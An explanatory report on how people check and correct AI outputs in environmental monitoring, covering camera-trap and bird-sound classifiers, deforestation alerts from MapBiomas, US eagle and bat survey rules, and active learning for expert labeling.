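# Human oversight of AI tools in environmental management: who checks species and land-use predictions, and what happens to corrections

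## How AI tools turn images, sound and satellite data into environmental decisions

Environmental agencies, researchers and conservation groups use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify species in photographs and sound recordings, predict where species live, and map land use and forest loss. The models make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a human in the loop, which means that a person routinely reviews, corrects or labels a model's outputs. That person may be the developer who builds the model, the data analyst who runs it on a survey, a species expert, a volunteer, the agency officer who has to act on the result, or a landholder whose field appears on the map. Each of them sees and can change a different part of the process.

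### Camera traps and sound recorders

A camera trap, usually mounted on a tree, takes a burst of pictures when something warm moves in front of it. Many projects now pass those pictures to SpeciesNet, a free classifier from Google. A classifier is a model that assigns an image, a sound clip or a map cell to a category. In *Where wild things roam*, Birch and Morris (2026) describe how a companion model, MegaDetector, first picks out the images that contain animals and the pixels that the animals occupy. SpeciesNet then gives each animal one of 2,498 labels and a confidence score. The score is a number the classifier attaches to its answer, and it is not necessarily the probability that the answer is right.

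After the developers release the model, the data analyst makes the next choices. Sharma and Zhao (2026), in *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, advise analysts to enter the country where the pictures were taken. The software then discards species that do not occur there, so it cannot label an Australian picture "lion". Someone must also set a threshold, the score above which an output counts. Wildlife Insights, the online platform where SpeciesNet started, uses 65% for a species name and 95% for "blank", meaning no animal. Users see no result below those thresholds, according to its guide for people who check the images, *Reviewing Identifications*.

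The reviewer opens an image, sees the model's suggestion, and accepts it, edits it or marks the image as blank. The platform then replaces "Computer vision" with the reviewer's name as the author of the identification and logs the time. Reviewers can also group images taken within the same few minutes and identify the whole group at once, which makes the work very fast. Wildlife Insights cites a University of Queensland field course in which about 50 students verified a survey of more than 130,000 images in an hour. That is roughly 1.4 seconds of one student's time per image, so the students can only have glanced at most images.

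In Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days*, the ecologist Daniel Thornton says the traditional routine, in which undergraduates name the animals and a graduate student verifies the names, takes six to seven months and sometimes a year. *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation* (Birch and Morris, 2026) describes other arrangements. For Idaho's wildlife agency, SpeciesNet sorts the pictures by species and experts do the final review. Online volunteers used to label the images of the Snapshot Serengeti project in Tanzania, but the pictures came in faster than they could label them, and the project ran a backlog of 11 million through SpeciesNet in days. An Australian group of users took on the developer's role by retraining the model on local species it could not identify. Labels that people have verified on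 Wildlife Insights can also become training data for later versions.

Sound recordings go through a similar chain. A recorder runs in a forest or a marsh, and a program such as BirdNET, which recognizes bird sounds, lists the species it detects with a score for each. The analyst's choice of threshold, the minimum score for accepting a detection, matters a great deal because it trades false positives (reports of species that are not there) against false negatives (species that are there but that the model misses). *Optimisation of passive acoustic bird surveys* notes that low thresholds raise recall, the share of real cases that the model reports, but lower precision, the share of its reported detections that are right. The published version, *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys*, used 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 places around the world and gave the two measures equal weight.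 The best threshold for detecting individual calls was 0.1 to 0.3. For describing the whole bird community it was around 0.5, plausibly because a single false positive is enough to add a species to the list.

No single score threshold suits every species, either. Thompson, Ducey and colleagues (2025), in *A post‐processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition*, found that BirdNET's scores can be a poor guide to its accuracy, and they set a separate threshold for each species. The BirdNET Team's *birdnet_calc_threshold* is a tool for doing this. People listen to a set of detections and mark each one 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the software calculates the score needed for each species to reach a chosen precision. Since the listeners hear only what BirdNET reported, their marks contain no information about the calls it missed. Finding those calls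 requires someone to annotate whole recordings. *Optimizing BirdNET*, a post from the British Ornithologists' Union (BOU), calls such expert annotation essential because BirdNET frequently misses some species.

Managers often need to know a species' occupancy, the share of sites where it is present, more than they need single records. Repeat observations allow occupancy models to account for missed detections. If a camera has a 40% chance of recording a resident animal in any one week, the chance of five weeks in a row without a detection at an occupied site is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. An occupancy model uses the pattern of weeks with and without detections to estimate both the weekly chance of detection and the share of occupied sites. The basic model treats every detection as real, so it does not account for false positives.

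### Species distribution models

A second kind of tool, the species distribution model, predicts where a species can live from environmental data such as climate and known records from cameras, sound recorders and human observers. Volunteers supply most of the records. For *SAGE*, a benchmark covering 5,771 plant species, Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026) trained such models on nearly 90 million sightings from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an open database. Such sightings don't show where people looked for a plant and found none. They are also concentrated near roads, in rich countries and among conspicuous species. Fewer than 7% of the world's five-kilometer grid cells contain any records.

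Analysts can adjust the data before the model runs. Arens and colleagues removed sightings from outside each plant's native range and prepared one version of the data that merged all sightings of a species within the same square kilometer. Species experts can also review the models afterwards. *Inteligencia Artificial para la conservación y uso sostenible de la biodiversidad* (2025) describes Colombia's BioModelos service, where modelers have produced at least 8,700 maps and experts choose the best model for each species. Colombian agencies use the results to look for more places to protect.

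A US rule on wind farms and eagles uses a similar kind of map to help decide which permit a project can get. Operators can seek a permit that covers eagles accidentally killed by turbines. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Permits for Incidental Take of Eagles and Eagle Nests* (2024) allows the simpler "general" permit only where modeled eagle abundance stays below set values all year. The limit is 0.821 for bald eagles from mid-February to late May and 0.081 for golden eagles in spring. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology derives the abundance estimates from eBird, its collection of birdwatchers' records, accounting for detection rates, topography and habitat. The company must also survey for nests and keep every turbine at least two miles from a golden eagle's nest and 660 feet from a bald eagle's.

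The map affects how much an applicant pays. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Wind Energy Eagle Incidental Take Permits* lists a fee of $11,000 for a large project with a general permit and at least $28,000 for a specific permit, for which officers review the application. The rule fixes the year of the estimates of eagle abundance, so the Service still judges a site in 2026 by the estimates for 2020.

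### Satellite maps and forest alerts

Satellite classifiers sort squares of ground, often 10 or 30 meters across, into land-use classes, or flag those where vegetation has disappeared. Global Forest Watch, an online monitoring service, combines four alert systems, three that use optical images and one that uses radar, which works through cloud. An alert starts at low confidence, moves up when later satellite passes also show loss, and reaches the highest level when two systems flag the same spot (Berger, Carter and colleagues, 2026, *Looking for the Quickest Signal of Deforestation or Vegetation Disturbance Globally?*).

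"Confidence" has a different meaning here than it does for SpeciesNet. In the newest of the four systems, it is based on a count of unusual observations, with two or three making a low-confidence alert and four or more a high-confidence one, according to Global Forest Watch's *Near-Real-Time Disturbance Alerts for All Vegetation Globally are Now Available on GFW*. Berger and colleagues write that false positives almost disappear at the highest confidence level, because systems with different data rarely make the same error. That is a good reason to trust those alerts, but only in the tropics, where more than one system operates. Agreement between systems also cannot reveal a clearing that all of them missed.

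Another model then predicts the likely cause. Carter, Berger and colleagues (2025) report in *See What's Driving Deforestation Alerts for the First Time* that people labeled its training data by inspecting high-resolution satellite images. The software labels a square only if its score exceeds 0.75, and in most cases gives a whole patch the most common label within it. Most of its mistakes confuse farming with mining, or floods with wildfires. Rangers, Indigenous communities and conservation groups use the alerts to decide where to investigate, sometimes on foot. According to Global Forest Watch Pro's *Moving beyond forest monitoring with new Alerts updates*, companies use them to check whether their suppliers keep commitments not to convert natural land. The landholder is involved only if somebody visits or the rules provide a way to object.

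### Verification, validation and the decision

Verification means checking a single output, such as one photograph or one alert. Validation means measuring how often the model is right on a representative sample of its outputs. People often use the two words interchangeably. In Wildlife Insights' *Identify images*, users are invited to "validate" the model's suggestions one by one, which is verification. *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the same word for visits to alert sites in Perekezi, Malawi, where a field team found active deforestation. The visits confirmed the alerts at those sites but could not show how much clearing the system had missed, which would have required visiting places without alerts as well.

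The published figures for SpeciesNet, reported by Birch and Morris, come from a validation on camera-trap projects that the developers had kept out of training. The model found 99.4% of the images with animals. It gave a species name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right. So about 78 animals in 100 get the correct species name, about five get a wrong one, and the rest get no species name, though they may get a broader label such as "cat family". A name counts as right if it matches the reference label, the answer that testers treat as true. That label usually comes from an expert, who can also be wrong.

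Map-makers use different terms for the same measures. *deFOREST* (2025), a comparison of methods for detecting tree loss, uses "user's accuracy" for precision, "producer's accuracy" for recall and "commission errors" for false positives.

Neither kind of check settles what to do. Decisions on eagle permits changed while the estimates behind them stayed fixed. According to National Law Review's *What to Watch for in 2026* (2026), the Fish and Wildlife Service issued no general permits to wind farms between early January 2025 and mid-January 2026, then issued 34 in two weeks, after the industry had sued. The Service's *Current Eagle Take General Permits* (2026) shows new ones through July. Applicants certify that they meet the criteria and receive coverage automatically, without an officer weighing each case, according to National Law Review. The agency therefore made its main judgment when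 it wrote the thresholds into the rule.

### A worked example: 1,000 lynx in 100,000 images

In a hypothetical survey of 100,000 images, 1,000 show a lynx. A model detects the lynx in 90% of those and wrongly reports one in 1% of the other 99,000.

| | Lynx in the image | No lynx | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a lynx | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Model reports no lynx | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
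| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90%, and precision is 900 divided by 1,890, or about 48%. The model classifies 98.9% of all the images correctly, but more than half of the images it reports as lynx show no lynx. This happens because lynx are so rare that the false reports from 1% of the images without them outnumber the correct reports from 90% of the images with them. If 10,000 of the images showed lynx, the same model would make 9,000 correct reports and 900 false ones, and its precision would be about 91%. Precision measured in a forest where lynx are common therefore does not apply to one where they are scarce.

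An expert who opened all 1,890 reported images and made no mistakes would remove the 990 false positives but would not find the 100 missed lynx. Those are among the 98,110 images that were not reported, about one in every 980. A random check of 1,000 of those images would find about one lynx on average. Lowering the threshold would send the expert some of the missed lynx, along with many more false positives.

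A lynx picture that the AI misses matters little if the same camera caught the animal again a minute later, because the site still counts as occupied. If it was the only picture from a valley at the edge of the range, the lynx's presence there goes unrecorded. Counts that rely on confirmed reports can also miss animals, even without AI. Norway and Sweden estimate their lynx population from family groups. According to *Inventering av lodjur 2025*, local people report tracks and sightings, which officials then confirm in the field. Confirmation protects the count from mistaken reports, but it cannot add a family that nobody noticed.

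People who build and use these tools hold five broad views on who should check what. Some want a person to check every output before anyone uses it, as the Brazilian service MapBiomas Alerta does with deforestation alerts. Advocates of active learning, in which the model helps choose what experts label next, would rather have experts label the examples that improve the model most. Others take a statistical approach, in which people check a random sample and use the errors they find to correct the totals. Thornton and colleagues would go from photographs to analysis without routine review for most mammals, as summarized in The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026). Still others want landholders to be able to contest the map, since Brazil ties rural credit to satellite data on deforestation and a farmer can be refused a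 loan because of a mapping error.

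## The case for checking every output before it is used

The argument for checking every output is that a single wrong record can do harm. A classifier can make many mistakes and still give a usable estimate of how much forest a country lost, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. That does not help a farmer whose eucalyptus harvest the classifier has mistaken for the clearing of native forest. Supporters of full checking say that when an output will serve as evidence about one farm, one building site or one rare animal, average accuracy is irrelevant, and a trained person should confirm that output before anyone uses it.

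AI outputs can have large consequences. In Brazil, ten financial institutions blocked R$1.8 billion in rural credit after finding deforestation alerts on the properties, according to MapBiomas' *Relatório Anual 2025* (2026). A European Union regulation restricts imports of products from land deforested after 2020, and MapBiomas' *Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026) estimates that it could affect about 264,000 Brazilian rural properties. In the United States, one recording that software attributes to a protected bat can be enough to establish that the bat lives on a construction site. A misidentification can also create a record of a rare species where it does not live.

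### How MapBiomas Alerta checks an alert

MapBiomas is a network of Brazilian universities, non-profit groups and technology companies. Its service MapBiomas Alerta collects deforestation alerts from other systems rather than detecting deforestation itself. For 2024 it used eleven sources, including Brazil's space research institute (INPE), the University of Maryland and several non-profits. Those systems scan large areas often, using images with pixels 10 to about 60 meters across. MapBiomas treats each alert as a signal that deforestation may have happened, and likens its own checked record to a photograph documenting the event.

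Software first merges alerts from different systems that cover the same ground and discards any that overlap with clearings already published. In an earlier description by MapBiomas, the software also discarded alerts on land that the network's annual maps showed as farmland or planted forest. With that filter, a map error could cause the software to discard an alert for a real clearing before anyone looked at it. The current description mentions only discarding alerts that overlap with published ones.

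Trained analysts then verify each remaining alert, a step MapBiomas calls "validation". Each team covers one biome, or major natural region, such as the Amazon or the Cerrado savanna. The analysts rely mainly on monthly images from the satellite company Planet, with pixels of 3.7 meters. If they see no loss of native vegetation, they reject the alert and record the reason, such as a plantation timber harvest, work on existing farmland or a seasonal change in the plants. If the clearing is real, they choose one image from before and one from after, each covering at least 700 by 700 meters to show the surroundings.

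The analysts next redraw the boundary, because the original alert is often too coarse to show whose land was cleared. They mark samples of cleared and uncleared ground on the images. A Random Forest classifier, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then labels the other pixels as cleared or uncleared. Software smooths the outline, which can change its area by up to 5% in either direction. So although a person decides whether a clearing took place, a second model largely determines how many hectares it covers. The analysts also record the likely cause, such as farming, mining or a new road.

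Software compares the outline with public records of rural properties, protected areas, clearing permits and embargoes. A supervisor for the biome then audits the outline, and the service publishes the confirmed clearings every week, with a report for each registered property they touch. The supervisor audits only redrawn outlines, and so does not see alerts that an analyst wrongly rejected. The recorded reason for a rejection at least allows somebody to reopen the question later.

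### How many alerts fail the check

*RAD2024*, MapBiomas' annual report on deforestation (Del Lama, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), states that the source systems supplied 246,802 outlines for 2024. Merging the overlaps left 153,886 alerts. Analysts confirmed 39.6% of these and rejected 40.2% as false positives. Another 19.3% were duplicates, typically neighboring alerts that belonged to the same clearing, and analysts could not observe the site for 0.8%.

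The national figures hide very large differences between biomes. The last column below gives the precision of the alerts, leaving out the duplicates.

| Biome | Alerts examined | Confirmed | False positives | Duplicates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52,086 | 29,547 | 6,364 | 15,087 | 82% |
| Caatinga (dry forest and scrub) | 29,168 | 17,835 | 6,881 | 4,322 | 72% |
| Cerrado (savanna) | 22,532 | 10,035 | 4,941 | 7,471 | 67% |
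| Atlantic Forest | 43,909 | 3,156 | 38,746 | 1,988 | 8% |
| Pampa (grassland) | 3,692 | 211 | 3,427 | 37 | 6% |
| Pantanal (wetland) | 2,484 | 199 | 1,537 | 748 | 11% |

In the Atlantic Forest, analysts rejected about twelve false alerts for every clearing they confirmed. Harvests on tree plantations are a common source of error there and in the Pampa, while burned and flooded land causes errors in the Pantanal. Banks that acted on the raw alerts in those regions would mostly be penalizing people who had cleared nothing. In the Amazon, there are between four and five real clearings for each false alert, so the case for checking every alert depends much more on how much harm a mistake would do.

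A system with low precision in its raw alerts may still be well designed. Developers who know that analysts will inspect every alert can let doubtful cases through, since an analyst can dismiss a false positive in a few minutes, while a missed clearing may never be detected. The same settings would be a poor choice for a service without analysts.

MapBiomas published 46,170 confirmed clearings for 2025, covering 984,794 hectares. The annual total fell below a million hectares for the first time since the series began in 2019.

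A published alert can still be wrong. When an environmental agency or a user of the platform sends a reasoned objection, the team examines the site again, if necessary with images from other satellites. It can then correct the alert's outline or cancel the alert. Cancelled alerts are removed from the map and the statistics but stay in the database under their codes. Del Lama and colleagues count 1,060 cancellations from 2019 to 2024, or 0.2% of published alerts.

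The team reopens a case when somebody objects, and many landholders may not know about an alert or have any reason to contest it, so the 0.2% figure is not the error rate of the checked alerts. Measuring that rate would require a new inspection of a random sample of published alerts. Cancellations vary by region in the expected direction, at about 1% of published alerts in the Atlantic Forest and 0.2% in the Amazon, though landholders in the Atlantic Forest may also complain more.

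*RAD2024* also gives two different tests for canceling an alert. In the methods chapter, the team cancels an alert when it cannot confirm that native vegetation was lost. A box in the results chapter allows cancellation only when evidence proves that the vegetation was not native. If the images are ambiguous, an objection to the alert would succeed under the first test but fail under the second.

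### What a confirmed clearing does not settle

MapBiomas Alerta confirms that vegetation has been lost, and leaves public agencies and financial institutions to decide whether the clearing was legal and who was responsible. MapBiomas says it is not responsible for their decisions because its alerts are "objective and concrete data" about the loss of vegetation.

That division of labor is reasonable, but it means a bank can have a correct alert and still reach a wrong conclusion about a borrower. By MapBiomas' count, 96% of the clearings published for 2025 show at least one sign of irregularity, such as a missing permit or an overlap with a protected area. Those signs come from comparing the outlines of the clearings with government databases. MapBiomas warns that the permit records may be incomplete, especially for municipal permits and for state permits issued before 2018. A farmer with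 a valid municipal permit could therefore appear to have cleared land without one, and the analyst who inspected the satellite image could not have noticed the error.

Enforcement also depends on much more than a good alert. Of the area cleared from 2019 to 2025, 42.0% overlaps with an embargo, infraction notice or other enforcement action, and 29.2% overlaps with a permit. Some land has both, so 64.6% has at least one of the two, compared with 5% in the report for 2019. These are shares of the cleared area, not of the alerts. An overlap also does not prove that the alert prompted the action, because the agency may have learned about the clearing in another way.

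The state figures suggest that checking is not the main constraint. Enforcement actions overlap with 82.4% of the cleared area in Amazonas but only 12.7% in Maranhão, which has had the largest cleared area of any state for three years in a row. Permits explain part of the difference, since they cover 40.8% of the cleared area in Maranhão and almost none in Amazonas. But analysts confirm alerts from both states in much the same way, and the response then depends on the agencies and their records.

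### Who checks a bat recording

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Range-wide Indiana Bat and Northern Long-Eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (2026) differ somewhat on who should check what. They describe how developers of projects such as roads or pipelines can find out whether protected bats use a site. They cover the two species in the title and the tricolored bat. The surveys are voluntary, and developers can instead assume that the bats are there.

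Surveyors who use sound place recorders in suitable habitat from sunset to sunrise. Software approved by the Service assigns the recorded calls to species, and the surveyor goes through the results for each site and each night. The software also calculates a p-value, which indicates how easily misidentified calls of other species could explain the apparent detections. A low value is evidence that the bat was really there. Three outcomes are possible:

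- The software attributes no files to a protected species. Nobody has to look any further.
- It attributes at least one file to a protected species, with a p-value of 0.05 or less. The surveyor either accepts that the species is present or has an expert look for a false positive.
- It attributes at least one file to a protected species, with a p-value above 0.05. The surveyor either assumes presence anyway or has an expert examine the recordings.

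The guidelines therefore do not require a person to confirm a bat detection before it counts. They require manual review, which the Service calls qualitative analysis, only when a surveyor wants to overturn the software's result.

The reviewer must have several years of experience and up-to-date skills in identifying bats by their calls. Reviewers typically have also recorded bats of known species and worked with calls from many habitats. The Service will not consider a survey report without the reviewer's name and résumé. The reviewer starts with the files that the software labeled as the protected species. If the reviewer cannot confirm the bat from those, they check other files that might contain it. With two of the approved programs, that means every file with calls at or above 38 kilohertz (40 for the tricolored bat), including files the software could not identify. This second step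 can find a bat that the software missed, but reviewers take it only where the software has already reported the protected species.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service prefers reviewers to accept the software's identification of a protected bat species unless they can clearly explain why the call could not belong to that species. Some corrections are simple, as when the software labels a big brown bat flying among dense vegetation as a northern long-eared bat. Indiana bats and little brown bats are harder to tell apart because their calls partly overlap, and an expert may have no clear reason to choose one over the other.

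The Service has a sensible reason to ask for a clear justification before a positive result is overturned. Developers often gain from a negative result, and under these rules they can send the positive results to an expert and leave the negative ones alone. A review of only the positives will mostly remove bats from the record, and asking for a justification limits that bias. Supporters of full checking might object that the Service is deferring to a machine where a mistake is especially serious. Once a survey has established that a bat is present, further surveys at the recommended effort cannot reverse the finding, whereas a negative result normally stands for at least five years.

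The Service deals with missed bats mainly by requiring more recording. The minimum for each 123 acres of habitat is 10 detector-nights (one detector-night is one recorder running for one night) for the Indiana bat and 14 for the other two species. The aim is 90% confidence in a negative result. As a rough illustration, if nights were independent and a resident species had a 21% chance of being detected on each detector-night, ten detector-nights would detect it about 90% of the time, since 0.79¹⁰ is about 0.1. A single night without a detection would then be weak evidence that the species was absent, and having an expert listen to the recording again would not help if no bat had flown past the microphone.

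Where similar-sounding western species share the range of the northern long-eared or tricolored bat, the Service has not approved any program for use on its own. If one program detects neither bat there, surveyors should run a second one to confirm the result, so the second check is also automated.

### Cost, delay and missed clearings

MapBiomas can check every alert partly because the number of alerts is manageable. Snapshot Serengeti's backlog of 11 million pictures was about 70 times as large as the set of alerts that MapBiomas's Brazilian analysts examined for 2024. A person can also lose a loan because of a single alert, whereas one more picture of a common antelope rarely changes anything. Both differences weaken the case for checking every such picture.

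Even at its smaller scale, MapBiomas has had to limit its checking. In the first half of 2023, its analysts examined every alert from a new system for the Cerrado, SAD Cerrado. There were so many that since July 2023 they have considered only those larger than 10 hectares. Smaller clearings can still enter through another system, INPE's DETER, which detects clearings as small as one hectare in the Cerrado. To save time, the analysts also inspect and redraw SAD Cerrado alerts in one step and use 10-meter images.

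These choices affect the statistics as well as the workload. The number of Cerrado alerts awaiting inspection fell by 75.5% between 2023 and 2024, and Del Lama and colleagues attribute part of that drop to the 10-hectare filter. The confirmed cleared area fell by 41% over the same period, so the drop in alerts overstates the decline in deforestation.

Some alerts also have to wait because clouds hide the ground or too many arrive at once, and the backlog can last for years. In *RAD2024*, published in 2025, the team was still working through additional Cerrado outlines for 2021. The number of confirmed clearings for that year rose from 85,560 in *RAD2024* to 90,271 in the report published in 2026.

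An ordinary alert takes 30 to 90 days to get from detection to publication. That is fast enough for an embargo imposed from an office, but too slow to catch someone cutting down trees. MapBiomas therefore suggests that agencies plan field operations directly from the source systems, without waiting for its analysts. This is an important concession, and I think it is essentially right, because a false alert wastes a ranger's trip, but the visit itself checks the alert before anyone is fined.

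The most serious objection is that analysts cannot inspect clearings that no system reports. MapBiomas acknowledges that it depends on the quality of its source systems to keep omissions low. To test how much they miss, it added outlines from PRODES, the government's annual deforestation survey, and inspected them in the same way. For the Cerrado in 2020, this added 22,628 confirmed clearings covering 213,201 hectares, about a third of all the clearing now on record there for that year. In the Amazon, the additions made up about 12% of the cleared area recorded for 2021.

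MapBiomas responded by supporting new detection systems designed for individual biomes, which has reduced the omissions. Outside the Cerrado, the systems still detect native grassland loss poorly because most of them look for tree loss. In the Pampa, where grassland is the main vegetation, analysts generally record its loss only when it happens beside a forest clearing that has already triggered an alert. The 583 hectares that MapBiomas reports for the Pampa in 2025 therefore leave out most of the grassland that farmers plowed up that year.

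## The case for sending experts the examples that teach the model most

A MapBiomas analyst who confirms a clearing resolves one alert. If the answer were also used to train a model, it could improve predictions for thousands of other places. Advocates of active learning regard expert time as the scarcest resource in monitoring, so they want experts to label the examples that would improve the model most.

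Experts have too little time to label every image. Miao, Liu, Getz and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Iterative human and automated identification of wildlife images* that one trained expert needs about 200 full working days to label a million camera-trap images, and that a modest survey of about 80 cameras takes millions of images a year. Many of those labels would teach the model little. In their images from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, baboons, warthogs and waterbucks make up more than 60% of the animal pictures, and only 22 pictures show a pangolin. An expert who labeled pictures at random would spend most of the day on three species that the model already recognizes well.

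### The active learning loop

McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a review written partly as a tutorial for ecologists, divide the process into six stages:

1. An expert labels a small starting set, usually drawn at random. A model with no training on the task gives scores too poor to guide the choice of examples, a difficulty known as the cold-start problem.
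2. The model runs over the remaining images or sound clips (the "pool") and gives each one a probability for every class.
3. A selection rule ranks the pool and picks a batch, commonly of 20 to 100 items.
4. The expert labels the batch.
5. Software retrains the model on all the labels collected so far.
6. The cycle repeats until the labeling budget runs out or the model reaches a target accuracy.

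A project that stops labeling once the model reaches a target accuracy needs a separate set of labeled examples to measure that accuracy, and experts have to spend time labeling those too. Most of the studies in the review avoided this problem by stopping after a fixed number of labels.

The third stage distinguishes active learning from other ways of keeping a human in the loop. A volunteer who corrects whatever picture comes up next also produces training data, but nobody chose that picture for its value to the model.

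### Choosing the uncertain cases

The simplest selection rules send the expert the items the model is least certain about. Three formulas for measuring this uncertainty are in common use. Let p₁ be the highest class probability the model gives an item and p₂ the second highest.

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁. The rule picks the items with the largest values.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂. The rule picks the items with the smallest values, where two classes nearly tie.
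- Entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, summed over all the classes. It is zero when the model puts all the probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The rule picks the largest values.

Suppose a model gives three pictures the following probabilities for lynx, wildcat and fox.

| Picture | Lynx, wildcat, fox | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
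| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

Margin sampling selects picture A for the expert to label, while least confidence and entropy select picture B. A label for A helps the model separate lynx from wildcats, which is useful if confusing the two is what spoils the survey. Picture B could be more broadly informative, or it could be too blurry for the expert to identify either.

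All three rules rank C last. If C is really a wildcat, the expert will probably never see it, because the rules prioritize examples the model is uncertain about, and the model is confident in its wrong label for C.

### Choosing for variety

Selecting pictures by uncertainty has another weakness when an expert labels in batches. The 100 most uncertain pictures may include dozens of frames of the same animal at dusk, and labeling more than the first few improves the model very little.

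Diversity rules use embeddings to avoid picking items that are too similar. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an image or a clip, and items that the network treats as similar get similar numbers. One widely used rule, called k-center or core-set selection, repeatedly picks the item farthest from everything already labeled or picked. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with a labeled item at 0 and unlabeled items at 1, 2, 9 and 10. The rule first picks 10. It then picks 2, which is 2 away from the nearest labeled or picked item, while 1 and 9 are each only 1 away. An uncertainty rule might well have picked both 9 and 10.

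Diversity rules do not need reliable probabilities, so they work early on, when the model has been trained on few labels. But the item farthest from all the others can be an oddity, such as a recording from a faulty microphone. Other rules therefore select typical items from the densest parts of the pool, and many recent methods combine diversity with uncertainty.

### Two camera-trap studies

The best-known example of saving labels is *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (Norouzzadeh, Morris and colleagues, 2019), which used 3.2 million images from Snapshot Serengeti. A detector cropped out the animals, and a network trained on camera-trap pictures from elsewhere turned each crop into an embedding of 256 numbers. A small classifier then learned to identify species from the embeddings. It started with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen crops and received 100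 more labels in each round. The researchers retrained the embedding network after every 2,000 labels.

With about 14,000 labels, the system matched the 90.9% accuracy of an earlier model trained on the full 3.2 million images. Every selection rule beat random choice, and the k-center rule did best, though the researchers ran each one only once because of the computation required.

They report a cut of more than 99.5% in labeling effort, measured against labeling everything. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell object that huge camera-trap collections are full of near-duplicates and easy pictures, so a small random sample might also have been enough to train a good model. The 99.5% therefore combines the benefit of choosing examples well with that of not labeling the same scene thousands of times, and the pretrained networks also contributed.

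The detector also made decisions that no expert reviewed. It marked 133,769 pictures with animals as empty, about 16% of all pictures with animals. These pictures never reached the selection step, so no selection rule could have sent them to an expert.

Miao and colleagues studied a more realistic situation, in which new pictures and new species keep arriving. They divided labeled images from 60 cameras in Gorongosa into two groups to imitate two periods of fieldwork. The first group had 26 categories and the second had 41, including non-animal ones such as "fire". A model trained on the first group sorted the second group's training images by confidence. People labeled the 21.3% with low confidence, and the model's own predictions served as labels for the other 78.7%. The model's labels were right 92.4% of the time.

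The updated model averaged 77.2% accuracy across the 41 categories, compared with 75.8% for a conventional model trained with human labels for every image. This average weights each category equally. Results for individual species were uneven.

| Species | Human labels, full labeling | Human labels, active selection | Accuracy, full labeling | Accuracy, active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbuck | 17,938 | 2,079 | 88.8% | 82.4% |
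| Warthog | 17,400 | 4,224 | 87.4% | 79.7% |
| Bushbuck | 6,622 | 2,179 | 84.5% | 72.3% |
| Banded mongoose | 70 | 62 | 38.0% | 52.0% |
| Eland | 44 | 31 | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Serval | 41 | 32 | 45.0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy fell in all nine of the largest categories, so the share of all images identified correctly almost certainly fell too. The rarest species had only 20 test images each, so the serval's improvement is a difference of three images.

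The choice of images also explains only part of the result. The new system used training techniques to learn from the machine-made labels and to balance common species against rare ones. In the paper's results table, average accuracy without those techniques was 69.2%, well below what full labeling achieved. The paper's text instead describes 69.2% as the result without human labels.

The team then ran the model on 623,333 new pictures from the same sites. It accepted 78.7% of its own answers. Two experts checked a random 1,000 of these and found 88.6% correct. If that rate holds for the rest, about 56,000 of the accepted pictures are mislabeled. The new pictures included 24 of African wild dogs, which conservationists had reintroduced, and five of leopards, which had returned on their own. Neither species was in the training data. The model flagged 24 of those 29 pictures for human review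 and confidently put the other five in the wrong categories.

For a study of how common waterbucks are, losing a few percentage points may be acceptable if it avoids four-fifths of the labeling. The five missed pictures matter more, because a returning predator may appear on camera only a few times.

### What frozen models changed

In the Serengeti study, the network that produced the embeddings kept changing as labels came in. Many recent projects instead take a large model trained by someone else, compute the embeddings once, and train only a small classifier on them. Retraining then takes seconds or minutes, so an expert can label a batch and see the effect in the same sitting.

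Freezing also reduces the number of labels needed, because a good pretrained model already places similar animals or sounds close together. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell cite work by Tamkin and colleagues in which pretrained models with well-separated classes needed up to five times fewer labels than models without pretraining. They also cite a study by Mohaimenuzzaman and colleagues in which updating the whole network during the loop gave better results than freezing it. Freezing therefore saves time but can reduce accuracy, and it is a poor choice when the pretrained model cannot tell the species apart.

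*The Search for Squawk* (Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) shows how quick the process can be with real experts. The system cuts recordings into five-second clips and computes the embeddings with a bird-sound model called Perch, or with a version of Perch also trained on coral reef recordings. The expert supplies one example of the wanted sound. The software finds the most similar clips, and the expert marks each as right or wrong. A simple classifier trained on those marks scores the whole collection, and the expert then labels another batch.

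The researchers used this loop for fish sounds on Indonesian reefs and for three birds on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, where 82 recording sites had produced 268,576 hours of sound. They had no recordings of the island's goshawk to start the search, so they used recordings of a similar-sounding hawk. Each of the ten classifiers in their results table took 20 to 43 minutes of expert listening. The classifiers' ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random clip with the sound higher than a random clip without it, ranged from 0.955 to 1.000.

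Those are excellent results for less than an hour's work. But ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how rare a sound is, so a high value can still come with low precision, as in the lynx example. The figures also come from a further round of listening, in which experts checked clips across the whole range of scores.

A third project, on two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers, shows why that extra listening was necessary. The team collected a fixed number of examples by similarity search and trained each classifier once, without active learning. When experts checked the 100 highest-scoring clips of adult 'Alawī, all 100 were correct. But the ROC-AUC for the same class was only 0.826, the lowest in the study, because the classifier was much worse at separating the less obvious clips.

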